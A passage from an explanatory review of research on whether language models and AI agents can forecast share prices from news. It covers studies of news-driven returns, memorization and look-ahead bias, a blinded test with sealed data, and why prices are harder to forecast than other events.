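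The drift also shrank over time. The strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices absorbed the news faster because more investors had begun to use such models. That is plausible, but chance could also explain part of the decline, since the standard error is about 2 for the one-quarter ratio and about 1.6 for the five-month ratio.

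Didisheim and colleagues found a much slower response to news in older data. They converted 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Much of the news about a company is predictable, since indebted companies attract articles about debt and young ones attract articles about growth. Known company characteristics explained about 8% of the variation in the embeddings. The researchers removed this part and traded once a month on the rest, which they call "pure news".

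The pure news portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of 132 patterns that earlier researchers had documented. Delaying trades by a month removed about half of the return, but some of it lasted for about a year and a half. This is strong evidence that investors used to react slowly to news, but weaker evidence of what investors could earn with a model now, since nobody had such tools for most of those years and the data end in 2022.

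In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), Chen and Pu had a leading American AI model search the web every night, starting in April 2025, and rate each of the roughly 1,000 largest American companies from −5 to +5. They collected the ratings before the market opened, so the model had no access to the outcomes. A portfolio of the 20 top-rated shares, bought at each day's open and sold at the next, gained about 50% by January 2026, while an index of all the companies gained about 26%. Chen and Pu reported an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.43 for the portfolio.

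Only the top of the ranking was useful. Across nearly 156,000 ratings, the correlation with the next day's return was zero to two decimal places, and the lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu think this is because good news is clear and consistent online, while company spin and social media noise obscure bad news. But in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, most of the profit came from bad news. The two studies used different models and sources, so both patterns could be real, but the disagreement makes it harder to trust either study's explanation.

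The live result is also less certain than it looks. It covers 158 trading days, so the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.3, and the draft gives that ratio as 2.43 in its abstract but 3.23 in its tables. Chen and Pu report that the portfolio beat its benchmark by 0.184% a day, but its total gain of 50%, against the benchmark's 26%, implies only about 0.1 points a day. The figures differ mainly because their regression gives the portfolio a β of about 0.3, which is very low for 20 large growth companies. Their portfolio's returns run from open to open, while standard market data run from close to close. If they didn't correct for this mismatch, it would lower the measured β and make the model look more skilled than it was.

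### Models that already know the outcome

Most tests use past events because live tests take years. This creates a look-ahead problem that older forecasting methods didn't have. A model trained on thousands of articles about the crash in Nvidia's share price on January 27, 2025 can appear to forecast it perfectly.

In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked models for past values of economic and financial variables, and the models often reproduced values from before their training cutoff almost exactly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) recounts that neither hiding identifying details nor telling the models to ignore anything after a certain date prevented this recall. It proposes a statistical test of whether a model's apparent forecasting power comes from memory, rather than a way to erase the memory.

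A language model's memory does not distort a test of its forecasts if its training data exclude the test period. *Large Language Models* (2024) makes this a formal condition for using a language model in prediction. Researchers can rarely check whether a model meets it, because AI developers seldom disclose their training data. An official cutoff date helps, but researchers have to take the developer's word for it.

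In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Jackson Wang (2026) measured how much memory can contribute to forecasts. AI agents decided whether to buy or sell short before 598 earnings announcements by 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, using only information that was public at the time. Each agent decided once with the company's name and once without it. In a separate memory check, a model received only the share's ticker symbol and the dates.

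| | Before the training cutoff | After the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, given only ticker and dates: direction right | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash agent, given the company's name: average profit per announcement | 0.33% | −0.26% |

The 53.3% comes from 137 announcements, too few to distinguish it from guessing. Over the whole sample, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 57.9% of the time with no information, while no agent that had read the headlines, rivals' results and short-selling data was right more than 54.5% of the time. When Wang hid the company's name, the Gemini agent's profit on announcements before the cutoff fell from 0.33% to 0.01%.

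The agents' other profits came mostly from buying. One small model bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements, which worked well in the rebound of 2020 and badly in 2026. None of the agents reliably beat a rule of always buying, and a simple regression on the same numbers did at least as well as each of them. Wang also tested 409 falls of 3% or more after bad news. Of the 385 falls it assessed, the Gemini agent classified 368 as larger than the news justified. It bought after 96% of all 409 falls, so it earned about as much as it would have by buying after every one.

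Wang's models were mostly small and cheap, and each ran only once. A stronger model might find something they missed, but it would also need to be tested for memorization.

Didisheim and colleagues checked whether memorization affected their results by repeating their test with two versions of a small model. One had seen only text published before each forecast, and the other had seen text up to 2022. Their Sharpe ratios were 1.63 and 1.61 respectively, so seeing later text did not help. But both are about half of the 3.1 from the main model. The researchers attribute the gap to the small model's weakness, which is reasonable, though a larger model can also memorize more.

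### The blinded test

Dehkordi and colleagues designed their test of S&P 500 shares to exclude look-ahead, memory and the selection effect together. They had six safeguards:

1. The models received only news that was public by 9:15 a.m.
2. A program removed names, dates and price moves from the news.
3. The team chose its models and settings using only data from 2025.
4. It fixed its hypotheses and code in advance and recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which would change if anyone altered a character.
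5. A software lock kept the 2026 prices sealed until the team had done this, and then released them once.
6. A log recorded every variant they tried, so that the deflated Sharpe ratio could allow for all of them.

Dehkordi and colleagues' own model, Laya-Fin, had an IC of 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.020 on the sealed data from January to July 2026. It went from picking the better of two shares about 52.2% of the time to 50.7%, which is barely better than guessing. The IC of the commercial model d1-ultra fell from 0.097 to 0.039, and that of a general language model they prompted for forecasts fell from 0.052 to 0.001.

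Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen Laya-Fin for its high score in 2025. After seeing the results, they found that the decline came entirely from ordinary days. On days with scheduled earnings reports, Laya-Fin's information coefficient rose from 0.106 in late 2025 to 0.134 in 2026.

Even on those days, the forecasts were of little use to a trader. Suppose a share closes at $100, the company publishes good news at 7 a.m., and the share opens at $104 and closes at $104.10. A test that measures from the previous close counts this as a 4.1% gain for the model, but someone who buys at the open earns 0.1%. Dehkordi and colleagues therefore split each day's move at the open. The three commercial models' ICs were between 0.074 and 0.077 for the overnight part and practically zero for the trading hours that followed.

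Even the overnight figure may overstate how well the models forecast prices. Premarket trading starts at 4 a.m., so part of the move had already happened when the models processed the news. The study doesn't show how much a trader could still have earned between 9:15 and the open.

The models also couldn't tell whether the market had overreacted or underreacted. By d1-ultra's estimates, prices had moved too little in 5,021 cases, but they did not catch up over the next 20 trading days. If models can't judge this, they can't profit from the market's mistakes, even when they understand the news.

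Trading costs would have cancelled out a small edge anyway. The strategies that held shares for a single day traded about 4.4 times their capital daily. If each trade costs 0.10% of its value, that comes to 0.44% of capital a day, or more than 100% a year. With trading costs of 0.10%, every main strategy lost money except one that traded on only a few days.

The later search for favorable conditions found Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in 2025, but the results did not hold up in 2026, even though the selection was strict. Only eight of the 75 combinations of model and condition passed a test on both halves of the 2025 validation data. On the 2026 data, five of those eight had effects in the wrong direction and the other three had small effects.

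The commercial models could often identify a company from a news summary with its name removed, since details such as a store count or a drug approval can reveal it. Given 400 disguised summaries and four possible companies for each, they picked the right one in 62% to 74% of cases. Guessing based only on how often each company was in the news would have been right in 28% of cases.

A model can recognize a company without remembering its returns. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the company names, d1-ultra's IC barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.029. Memory may still have helped the models, so the team has planned a cleaner test on news published after the models' release. The test starts with news from October 22, 2026, and will run for at least three months, including the next earnings season.

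### Weighing the evidence

| Study | Companies and period | Best tradable result before costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang | 4,123 American companies, 2021–2024 | Sharpe ratio 2.97 | Profit gone at costs of 0.20% |
| Didisheim and colleagues | American companies, 1996–2022 | 3.1, or 1.4 for large companies | Tools did not exist for most of the period |
| Chen and Pu | About 1,000 large companies, live, 2025–2026 | 2.43 for the top 20 shares | 158 days, inconsistent figures |
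| Wang | 56 large companies, 2020, 2022 and 2026 | No better than always buying | Few events after the cutoff |
| Dehkordi and colleagues | S&P 500, January–July 2026 | 1.88 | Only seven months |

Company size explains part of the disagreement. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, the difference in drift between a good and a bad score was about 0.17 percentage points for most companies and 0.98 points for the smallest. Small companies have fewer analysts, and their shares cost more to trade, so the largest profits are also the hardest to collect. Didisheim and colleagues argue that size matters little. When they drew random samples with about as many companies as their large-company group, the Sharpe ratio was 1.5, close to the large companies' 1.4. They conclude that large companies' share prices absorb news just as slowly, and that a portfolio of fewer companies spreads its risk less well.

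The holding period also matters. A seven-month test of 500 companies could easily miss a slow price drift spread thinly over many months and thousands of companies. So Didisheim and colleagues may be right about 1996–2022 even though nobody could profit from reading the morning's news about Microsoft in 2026. Monthly trading also costs much less than daily trading, so slow signals are a more promising source of profit.

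Live tests should count for more than historical ones, and the only live test here, Chen and Pu's, is favorable. Yet in the closest comparison Dehkordi and colleagues made, which kept only the tenth of d1-ultra's forecasts in which it was most confident, shares moved strongly in the predicted direction overnight but not reliably after the open. Chen and Pu's portfolio started from the open and still gained. Their model could search the web freely, which may have given it an advantage, or nine months of rising AI shares may have favored the companies it chose.

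Published studies may also understate how well models can forecast prices, because a trading firm with a model that works has good reason to keep it secret. But if such firms trade on news within seconds, they leave even less profit for outsiders. There is only weak evidence that someone using a public chatbot to pick large American shares can beat the market after trading costs. Whether it can help with small companies and longer holding periods is less settled.

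### Why prices are harder than other questions

On general questions about future events, AI models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

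This skill doesn't carry over easily to share prices, because forecasting them requires information that they don't already reflect. For example, futures prices implied a 95% chance of a December interest rate rise. A model that reads the news and answers "95%" gives an excellent forecast, with an expected Brier score of about 0.05, but it can't make money from that answer because futures prices already reflect it. Making money would require evidence that the true chance was different, such as 80% or 99%.

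A good share price forecast, unlike a good election forecast, also tends to become less useful as more people act on it. If enough traders follow it, they push the price to the forecast level, and later readers can no longer profit from it. Lopez-Lira and Tang's theoretical model includes this effect and predicts that profits shrink as more investors use capable AI.

Models may also be overconfident when they forecast prices. Dehkordi and colleagues asked models for the probability that a share would fall, stay about level or rise over five days relative to its market and sector. On average, d1-ultra overstated the probability of the outcome it rated most likely by about 26 percentage points.

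A model good enough at forecasting events could avoid part of the problem by predicting the news before the market does. Wang tried this with an earnings test in which the agents had to act before the companies reported. They guessed the direction of the price move correctly between 47.3% and 54.5% of the time. Four of 28 versions did significantly better than a coin toss, and all four had seen the company's name.
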